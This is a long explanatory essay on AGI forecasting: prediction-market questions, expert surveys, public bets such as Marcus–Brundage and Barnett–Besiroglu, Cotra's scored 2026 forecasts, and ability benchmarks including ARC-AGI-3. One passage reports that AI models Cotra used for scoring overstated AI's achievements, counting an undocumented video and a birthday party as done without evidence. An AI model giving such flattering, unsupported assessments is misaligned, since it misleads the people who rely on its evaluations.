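The stronger question's median date moved three and a half years further into the future during 2025, although AI improved a great deal that year. The number of forecasters meanwhile grew from about 1,500 to 1,800, so newcomers may account for part of the change. In August 2025, Metaculus put the weaker question's median at April 2027. Over the next ten months, that date slipped by 14 months, so the event stayed roughly two years away.

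Both dates moved much earlier after June 2026, when the Metaculus forecast for the stronger question was still 2033. The latest forecasts remain very uncertain. On Metaculus, the middle half of the probability runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger one.

### Do forecasters predict the tests or the idea?

Some forecasters clearly read the rules. One bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* staked 500 units of play money on "no", citing Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system rule. Even someone who thought AI was already very capable could reasonably make that bet.

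Other forecasts are harder to explain by the written criteria. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks about learning the game in under 30 minutes, and in November 2025 its median forecast was April 2026. The weaker AGI question allows far more practice, and Mollick thought the game was the last criterion left to meet, yet the median for that question was a year and a half later. The game question had 62 forecasters, while the AGI question had about 1,700. The larger group may also have doubted that earlier models had passed a proper Loebner-style test, or that anyone would check all four abilities in one system. But some of them were probably imagining a more capable system than the four tests require.

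The stronger question's median jumped by more than two years during 2026, which raises the same suspicion. AI was solving famous mathematics problems at the time, but that doesn't directly help a robot assemble a toy Ferrari. AI that speeds up research in general could also speed up robotics, and forecasters who changed their estimates for that reason would still be predicting the written criteria. Others may simply have felt that AGI was near.

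A system could also pass every test without being what most people mean by AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that Metaculus' stronger question will resolve because of a system that the market's creator would not call AGI, though the market is tiny. The creator worries that a rigid model with no way to develop new abilities might qualify. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for the large clock on the site's AI page, uses only one test, a high-quality adversarial Turing test. People who see the clock are unlikely to know that its date is for when an AI passes a conversational test.

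### How wording changes the answers of experts

AI researchers also give very different dates when a question's wording changes. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For a separate question, about when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, the even-chance date was 2116.

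Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps people think of things computers do well when asked about "every task", and of nurses and plumbers when asked about "every occupation". Neither date can be quoted as what researchers believe about AGI without the wording of the question.

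The survey's dates are now outdated, since it predates nearly all the systems discussed here. A newer survey, conducted in April and May 2026 by LEAP, a panel of experts and forecasters with strong records, used a more exact definition. It defined AGI as AI that surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times what a person costs. Lee reports a median of 2050. In June, the forecast for the stronger Metaculus question, which requires a robot, was 2033.

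The definitions explain at least part of that 17-year gap. Metaculus requires four specific achievements at any cost, while LEAP's definition covers most mental work and limits the cost. But the two groups of forecasters also differ, and LEAP's may have been too cautious. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and that superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it even more. To separate the effects of the definition and the panel, someone would have to ask the same people about both definitions.

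## Bets and dated predictions about specific tasks

Since 2022, people who disagree about how close AGI is have made bets and dated predictions about specific tasks, from emptying a dishwasher to planning a wedding. People who bet have to agree beforehand on what would prove each of them wrong. Someone can publish a dated prediction without anyone else's agreement, give each task a probability, and score the results later.

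### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic about generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

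| Task | Whose ability it matches | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the plot and characters | Ordinary adults | Untested |
| Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults | Probably met |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adults | Untested |
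| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults | Not met, but close |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts | Untested |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Experts | Not met |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient people | Not met |
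| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most proficient people | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The most proficient people | Disputed |
| Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient people | Probably met, but the agreed test has not taken place |

The tasks come from two lists that Marcus had proposed in earlier bets about AGI. He and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want an unpredictable advance in hardware to decide the bet and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help, and a program made by combining existing libraries doesn't meet the requirement for 10,000 lines of code.

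The proof task originally covered any proof in the mathematical literature. That could be a huge job, because one page may cite a theorem from another paper, which relies on several more. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the AI has to get all 20 right. The proofs may cite only results that are already in formal libraries or can be connected to them with a limited amount of extra reading.

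Developers may adapt a system to a task to some degree, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Some adaptation is allowed because people also need to see films before they can write good ones. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the outcome, and they may consult anyone and take months.

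A task counts as a success if AI could have done it within the cost limit, even if nobody tried. Brundage therefore can't lose merely because there is no market for AI-written obituaries. But the judges may have to estimate whether AI would have succeeded at a task that nobody gave it.

### The evidence on the ten tasks

The judges have not ruled, and the deadline is a year away. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the outcome, and several of the year's largest mathematical results came after he wrote.

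The novel-reading task was the first that an outside reviewer thought AI might have passed. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do it by the end of 2025, but could not do any four of the ten tasks. This agreed with Marcus's forecast. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025) had predicted that no single system would solve more than four by then. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus thought the number might be zero. The film task is harder because it also requires accurate vision, and even Astra misreads pictures that most people understand at a glance.

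Obituaries and legal briefs must not contain made-up facts, and Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, lists not making things up among the things machines still struggle with. This should be easier to fix in briefs, because software can look up every cited case in a legal database and reject any that don't exist, while no database contains every fact about a dead person's life. The obituary task also became harder when Marcus and Brundage clarified that they meant obituaries of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, which few ordinary adults could match.

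The evidence on games is mixed. Astra beat the median person on nearly all of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, but those are puzzles, and "almost any new video game" covers much more. Cotra's August review for Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes agents playing *Slay the Spire*, a card game that rewards long-term strategy. With software built specially for that game, the agents won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty but none of 21 at a harder setting.

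Length is no longer the main obstacle for code. According to another of Cotra's posts in Planned Obsolescence (2026), by February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were not perfect, and the bet requires code reliably free of bugs. Few human programmers could promise that for 10,000 lines, so the outcome depends a lot on how strictly the judges interpret "bug-free".

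AI appears furthest from the two literary tasks. In August Cotra still considered the writing of AI agents poor, even for research papers.

The discovery task is the hardest to judge. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is arguably a greater achievement than many discoveries that have won Nobel Prizes. But Alpöge guided Claude towards it, and mathematicians don't yet understand the proof, so it has hardly shifted their paradigm. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI revealed almost nothing about how it got the results it released in October, or how often its system failed. He thinks the system could be a step towards AGI or could have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answers. Generality matters less for this task than for AGI, since a narrow system can still make a great discovery. The judges will also have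 to decide whether mathematics counts as science.

AI can probably translate proofs into computer-checkable code well enough. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of such code, so a typical paper should not be too long to translate. No published trial appears to follow the bet's rule of 20 papers out of 20.

### What the odds do and don't reveal

Brundage gains $2,000 for his chosen charity if he wins and gives up $20,000 if he loses. If p is his chance of winning, he breaks even when 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p), so p is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. (Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet really decides who picks the charities. The break-even point is the same.)

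Suppose that the ten tasks are independent and that AI has the same chance q of managing each one. The chance of at least eight successes is then

45q⁸(1 − q)² + 10q⁹(1 − q) + q¹⁰.

This reaches 91% when q is about 89%. Brundage would need to be almost as confident about each task as about the whole bet, because he loses if more than two tasks fail.

The tasks are not equally likely to be achieved, since answering questions about a novel is much easier than writing one that could win a Pulitzer. If AI were certain to manage the seven tasks that don't require a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery, Brundage would need only one of the remaining three. If those three were independent, he would break even with a 55% chance of each. His best chance is in mathematics, so the whole bet could depend on whether the judges accept a theorem as a Nobel-calibre discovery.

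The tasks aren't independent, either. A model that could write a superb novel could probably write a good screenplay, and one that stopped inventing facts would improve at obituaries, briefs and film summaries. In the extreme case where all ten tasks succeed or fail together, each would need a 91% chance of success.

Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they say reflect Brundage's strong confidence. Someone who cared only about the money would take Marcus's side whether he thought Brundage had a 90% chance of winning or a 1% chance. Accepting a bet therefore reveals only a limit on a person's estimate. Marcus also got much better odds than he needed to make the bet worth taking. In early January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. If they were right,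 Brundage would lose about $16,000 on average.

One reader of the announcement objected that prize-calibre books and discoveries require far more than AGI, and something close to superintelligence. The reader is right under most definitions of AGI. An AI that could do everything an ordinary professional does might still fail all three prize-calibre tasks, so a win for Marcus would be only weak evidence against generality, though a win for Brundage would be strong evidence for it.

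### Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. According to Planned Obsolescence, she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by 31 December and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one, so she expected about four successes among the easier tasks and one among the harder ones. Where cost mattered, she imagined an AI with a budget close to what a person would charge for the work. The table gives her scoring of 13 August.

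| Field | Easier task | Result | Harder task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* about as often as a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a four-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
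| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that sell | Probably met | Make a text game or visual novel as good as, or better than, well-regarded ones | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is not far from a typical child's time. She prefers to compare computation, because she is interested in how efficiently a player learns. By her rough estimate of how much computation a child's brain does per second, Claude used much less than a child would to learn the game. That estimate is very uncertain, and Claude had presumably read a great deal about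 Pokémon during training.

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which was risky because they sometimes gave AI too much credit. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done, but when she asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Fable also judged that an AI had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it. Cotra agreed with Sol's judgement that this probably hadn't happened, but she suspected that an agent could do it if someone put in more effort and money than a child's party would normally justify.

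The forecast about a mathematics paper was ambiguous for a different reason. AI agents had resolved more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. She counted the forecast as beaten "in spirit" because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics. The autumn's results have since removed any doubt about the mathematics, but the agents' ability to write it up is still in doubt, as Alpöge's 250,000-page attempt to explain the Riemann proof illustrates.

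Counting the visual novel and the paper, AI had managed four of the ten tasks by 13 August, when about 60% of the forecasting period had passed. Cotra's probabilities implied five by the end of the year. She concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone can't support so exact a figure, because there were only ten tasks and two of the four successes are open to dispute. Her forecasts also overlap. An AI that can make a convincing ten-minute film can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute one. She later decided she had set those two tasks too close together.

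The differences between fields are more informative than the total. In July several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In 2025 AI had reached the gold-medal standard but failed on the hardest problem. But Cotra knew of no wedding that an AI had planned from start to finish, and she was confident that she would have heard of one because couples would pay for the service.

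### Why easily specified tasks come first

Many ordinary people have organised weddings, but almost none could solve the hardest Olympiad problem. The order makes more sense given Cotra's caveat that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

An Olympiad problem fits in a paragraph that contains everything a contestant needs, and developers can train a model on many thousands of similar problems and check its answers. A wedding planner starts with less information. The couple may not know what they want until they have seen three venues, and nobody has written down which relatives must not sit together. The planner may also have to deal with a caterer who doesn't reply or a photographer who raises the price. Developers can't hold ten thousand weddings to learn which seating plans lead to arguments.

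METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts that length about 20 times higher for a class of tasks with easily verified results than for METR's usual tasks, and calls a factor of well over 100 plausible. The post's author had expected a factor of about four. Both groups are software tasks, so models' skill at programming can't by itself explain the gap. The gap fits the early success with compilers, since anyone can run a compiler on existing programs and see whether they still work.

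This biases any list of predictions. People who want a bet to have a clear winner choose tasks with exact rules, and developers can train models on those same tasks. A forecaster who counts such successes tends to overestimate how much AI has improved at everything else. Partly for this reason, Cotra did not automatically raise her probabilities for full automation of AI research and other extreme milestones, even though smaller milestones were arriving early.

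To counter the bias, forecasters could look for tasks that are hard to spell out in advance but easy to judge afterwards. A couple know whether their wedding went well, and a shop's accounts show whether it made money. Vaguer wording would not remove the bias, because nobody could then score the prediction. Cotra included the party and the wedding in her list, and without them her forecasts would have made AI look better.

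### The bet that Barnett and Besiroglu conceded

A precise description doesn't make every task easy for AI, as a bet from April 2022 illustrates. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, were answering a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote Metaculus' stronger AGI question, and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of seven events would happen by 1 January 2026:

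- AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark.
- AI wins a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.
- A company uses hardware worth $1 billion, or more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, to train one model.
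- A robot washes dishes and puts them away without breakages, taking less than 120% of a person's time.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu also offered a version with a 2030 deadline at odds of 3:1 in their favour. One person staked $500 against their $500 on the earlier date, and another staked $1,500 against their $500 on the later one. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, years before either deadline. Barnett thought he had not yet lost but almost certainly would. Their terms allowed one event to happen, and AI's gold-medal score in 2025 would have counted as that event.

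Barnett later explained his mistakes in detail. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as a very hard test. After a model made a large jump on it, he downloaded the problems and estimated that about 80% needed only routine calculation. The previous record of 6.9% had made the test look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small and old model. He also learned that wrong programs could pass the APPS tests, that spending on training was already growing fast enough to reach $1 billion, and that many human drivers cover more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. He still thought he had judged one milestone correctly, the dishwashing robot, although he and Besiroglu had defined it down to the number of dishes and an error rate below 1%.

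Losing the bet changed his view of AGI less than a spectator might expect. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. He saw a good chance that this transformation would come in the 2030s without major delays, but the possibility of regulation, war or other setbacks made his median later. He had chosen milestones that he expected AI to reach well before AGI, so passing them showed that AI was better at tests than he had thought, but did not show how quickly it would change the economy.

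The offer was also a poor test of the post it answered, because someone who stakes $1,500 to win $500 needs a 75% chance of winning to break even. A reader who accepted the post's figure of 30% could sensibly refuse, unless they thought the seven events were much more likely than dangerous AI. Several readers pointed out this mismatch, and others noted that people who expect a catastrophe have little use for money afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, avoided the second problem in their own bet by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky will repay him with winnings if the world survives to 2030.

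### Ngo's predictions for 2025

In 2023, Ngo published a list of predictions along with his scale of human working time. He thought each one was more likely than not to come true by the end of 2025. He expected most of them to come true within about two years, but added nine months because other people would judge them by different standards.

Ngo predicted that AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. A single failure on such a task is enough to refute this, and much newer models failed at plenty of photo edits in 2026. He also predicted that AI would design, code and distribute whole apps by itself, apart from the most complex ones. AI scores on Vibe Code Bench, an app-building test, jumped within about six months of his deadline, so he was probably only a few months too early. He was probably too early in predicting coherent five-minute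 films as well, since Cotra could not find a good four-minute example in August 2026. But she required the AI to work from one paragraph, and Ngo did not say how much people could help.

Other items are hard to score. Ngo predicted that AI would write better business plans than any individual human, averaged over all the companies that had hired the consultancy McKinsey. To test this, each company would have to follow an AI's plan and a human's plan at the same time. People would have to agree on a test before scoring the predictions that AI would understand its own situation as well as a person does, or review papers better than most peer reviewers. By contrast, an ordinary survey could settle whether 5% of American adults report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot.

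He also listed things the best people would still do better than AI, including writing novels, following a plan over several days, doing manual work and making scientific breakthroughs. He counted new theorems among the breakthroughs, though he expected AI to have proved at least one. The best people lost their advantage in theorems within another year.

### Who was too optimistic?

Taylor found that the predictions about 2025 in her collection had mostly overestimated AI. Todd found that predictions for the 18 months to October 2026 had mostly underestimated it. The two reviews cover different periods and sampled different people. Taylor collected striking public claims, such as one that an AI agent would soon replace half of all white-collar jobs, and people who expect little to happen rarely announce it. Todd drew mainly on surveys and forecasting panels, where everyone answers the same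 question, including people who expect little to happen. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months.

A true-or-false score can also hide how close a prediction came. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million award. Taylor correctly marked this false. In a survey from December of that year, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. Todd credits AI with solving its first Millennium problem in September 2026, and it solved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. McLau's prediction was off by less than a year, while the median researcher's was off by about 28 years.

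The Marcus–Brundage bet has the same weakness. Brundage will lose $20,000 whether AI manages seven of the tasks or none. Cotra's forecasts have already been more informative, because she gave separate probabilities for five fields and scored them before the deadline. By August, readers could see that mathematics was well ahead of her expectations and logistics was roughly on schedule. One drawback is that she wrote the tasks and judged the results herself. Her January post compares AI with a top player of *Slay the Spire 2*, while her August review compares it with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice. AI failed by either standard, so the change did not affect the result, but an opponent with money at stake would probably have insisted on one version.

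Some forecasters don't bet on their predictions. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he said that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million each time and says he got no reply. Marcus has also dismissed forecasts without betting on them. In July 2025 he called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's prediction of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy". Todd now counts Schmidt among the few who got it right.

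In 2025 Besiroglu took the optimistic side of a new bet, wagering against Litt at 3:1 odds that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, for at most $100,000 each. This is much harder to game than a fixed set of problems like MATH, because the work has to be new and good enough for one of the field's leading journals. Two other people have bet $1,000 on whether Litt will say, on 31 December 2030, that AI has produced any interesting mathematical research. No developer can train a model on the answer in advance, but forecasting the result requires predicting Litt's taste as well as the progress of AI.

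## Tests of general ability: cognitive profiles and learning new tasks

A bet covers only the tasks that two people disagreed about, so its result reveals little about other tasks. Researchers have tried to measure generality more directly in two ways. Hendrycks and colleagues test a system on every main kind of human mental ability and publish the full profile of results. ARC Prize gives a system puzzles and games that are meant to be impossible to practise for, and measures how quickly it learns them.

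### Ten abilities, one score

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by giving many people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who are good at repeating lists of numbers are usually also good at repeating lists of words, the two tests probably measure one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of the theory's broad abilities for AI and gave each a maximum of 10 points.

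| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of a list as it changes | 2 | 4 |
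| Long-term memory storage | Remembering a user's corrections and applying them later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time, reading speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

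The weights were set equal to reward breadth, so speed, which includes moving a mouse pointer smoothly, counts as much as reasoning. If reasoning were worth 19 points and speed only one, GPT-4 would score 24% and GPT-5 61%, so this particular reweighting wouldn't change the scores much.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for each ability instead of publishing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do these tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Developers therefore have no single list of questions to train on, but two careful testers could give the same model different scores.

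In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now far behind the best models. A current model would surely do better at reasoning. Its score for storing memories is harder to guess because it depends partly on the tester. If a company's software saves notes about a user and gives them to the model the next day, one tester might count this as remembering and another as looking something up.

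### Can a strength make up for a zero?

A total lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could get a high total while completely lacking memory or reasoning. Fourati's alternative uses the generalised mean. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, this is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest scores.

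Suppose a system scores 100% in all ten abilities and then loses one completely. Its average falls only to 90%, but its geometric mean falls to zero because it is calculated by multiplying the scores together. To keep the formula usable, Fourati counts any zero as one in a million, which makes the geometric mean 25% and the harmonic mean about 0.001%. A system with 90% in every ability scores 90% by all three measures.

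Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. GPT-5's score is low mostly because it gets zero for storing memories. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be more than 50%, compared with 16% for GPT-5.

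The figure of one in a million has no particular justification beyond being small, and it affects the results. If a zero counted as one in a thousand instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would double, and its final score would rise from 24% to just under 30%.

As evidence for the stricter measure, Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's second set of puzzles. Those scores are closer to 24% than to GPT-5's ordinary average. But percentages on different tests don't share a unit, so the match may be a coincidence. The match also didn't last, since *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in this year's contest, with systems that run without an internet connection. Those systems were built to solve grid puzzles, and nobody would expect them to score 85% across all ten abilities.

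Stricter means also give odd results for people. A blind lawyer with full marks in the other nine abilities would have a geometric mean of 25%, though blind people can be excellent lawyers. A lawyer who had full marks except that they could not remember any new events would also score 25%, and could not learn the facts of a case. Fourati is right that some zeros are crippling. A good measure would have to distinguish those from the harmless ones by working out which abilities the others depend on, and choosing a different p does not do this.

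"Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates narrow and general systems on five levels of performance. Its grid is more lenient than an average because a system's level depends only on how well it does most cognitive tasks. If each of the ten abilities accounted for an equal share of those tasks, a system at the 99th percentile in nine abilities would be "Exceptional", the second-highest level, even if it could not store any memories.

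Using a stricter mean instead of an average can make AGI seem further away, but it doesn't change whether a system qualifies. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%. A system can average 100% only by getting full marks for every ability, and then every generalised mean is also 100%. The result can be different under the grid, because it sets no minimum for the weakest ability.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

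A psychologist might ask someone to repeat eight numbers backwards as a test of more general ability. People who can do it also tend to be better at following a complicated argument, because both tasks use the same limited memory. A computer program of a few lines can repeat a million numbers backwards but can't follow any argument, so the same task may reveal a lot about a person and almost nothing about a machine.

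The division into ten abilities has the same weakness, because it comes from how scores vary among people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Few people have a profile like that, and machines' abilities may not fall into the same ten groups. This also weakens part of Fourati's argument, which relies on evidence that human abilities support each other.

Researchers could test the assumption by giving several different working-memory tests to a hundred models. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, as is true of people, it makes sense to speak of a model's working memory. If not, a single working-memory score is misleading. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so researchers would have to compare models of similar overall strength. They could also check whether the score predicts anything useful, such as how often a model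 loses track of a long task.

A test can also measure something different when a model has seen too much of it. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its puzzles to measure reasoning, and they probably do for people who have never seen one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third benchmark, describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 on the earlier puzzles. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model matched numbers to the correct colours in its written reasoning, although the prompt neither explained the numbering nor mentioned the test. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. Gemini 3 may still have reasoned its way to its answers, but its score measured a mixture of reasoning and familiarity with the test.

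### Puzzles with a new rule each time

ARC Prize's first two benchmarks test the ability to work out a rule from very few examples, which is one part of learning as efficiently as people do. In the format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually three, with a "before" and an "after" in each pair. The test taker has to work out what changed, apply the same change to a new grid, and get every cell right within two attempts. In a simple puzzle, each "before" might contain several closed shapes, and each "after" might have the largest one filled in red.

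Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. The rules use only ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as the idea that an object stays the same when it moves or that a ring has an inside. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first benchmark and about five minutes to solve one from the second.

Before 2024, making language models larger did little to raise their scores on the first benchmark. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Larger gains came later from systems that adapt to each puzzle, either by training briefly on its examples or by reasoning at length before answering. On the second benchmark, the best contest score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

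Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87% on that benchmark's public leaderboard by running an open model on four graphics chips for twelve hours. Several copies of the model each write a program that turns the "before" grid into the "after" grid and test it on the examples. Another step then inspects their solutions and revises the answer. Frieder attributes the score to many small design choices rather than any single one. The engineering is impressive, but much of the credit belongs to the person who designed the procedure, which is of little use for anything except grid puzzles.

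Keeping puzzles secret doesn't fully prevent developers from preparing a model for them. A developer can have the model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, any secret puzzle will resemble something the model has practised. *ARC-AGI-3* says this has probably happened with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, intentionally or not.

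### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released its third benchmark in March 2026. It replaces puzzles with 135 small video games, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to use up to five keys, press an undo button or click on a cell. For example, the player might press a key, see a block slide left, and press the key again to find out whether walls stop the block.

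Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine the rules that the player has discovered so far. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

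The benchmark tests whether a player can explore, build a model of how the game works, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The earlier puzzles mostly didn't test these abilities together. Players of these games also have to decide which evidence to collect, whereas a puzzle supplies all of it at the start.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes to finish it. If people need h actions by the official baseline and the AI needs a, the AI scores

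(h / a)²,

up to a maximum that was originally 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. At that point, five times the baseline, ARC Prize stops the attempt to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game scored on five levels, for instance, the first counts for one fifteenth of the result and the last for a third. The overall score is the average across games.

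Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for an hour between two moves, or simulate a thousand moves in its reasoning, without penalty. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the model needs, but not how much computing power it uses.

A model could score 63% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline's efficiency in 63% of the games and completing no levels in the rest. Models that reached the score in these two ways would have very different weaknesses, so the replays that ARC Prize publishes are often more informative than the total.

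At launch the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok 4.20 scored zero.

### Who counts as human level

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the human score as 100%. The figure comes from a study of nearly 500 members of the public, not chosen for skill at puzzles, at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person came for 90 minutes and was paid about $130, plus $5 for every game completed. They had one attempt at each game, with a suggested limit of 20 minutes. About ten people tried each game.

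As with the second benchmark, the 100% means only that at least two people completed each game. ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that failed this standard, so the result was partly guaranteed in advance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, while only two of twelve completed another. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the people who tried the game completed it.

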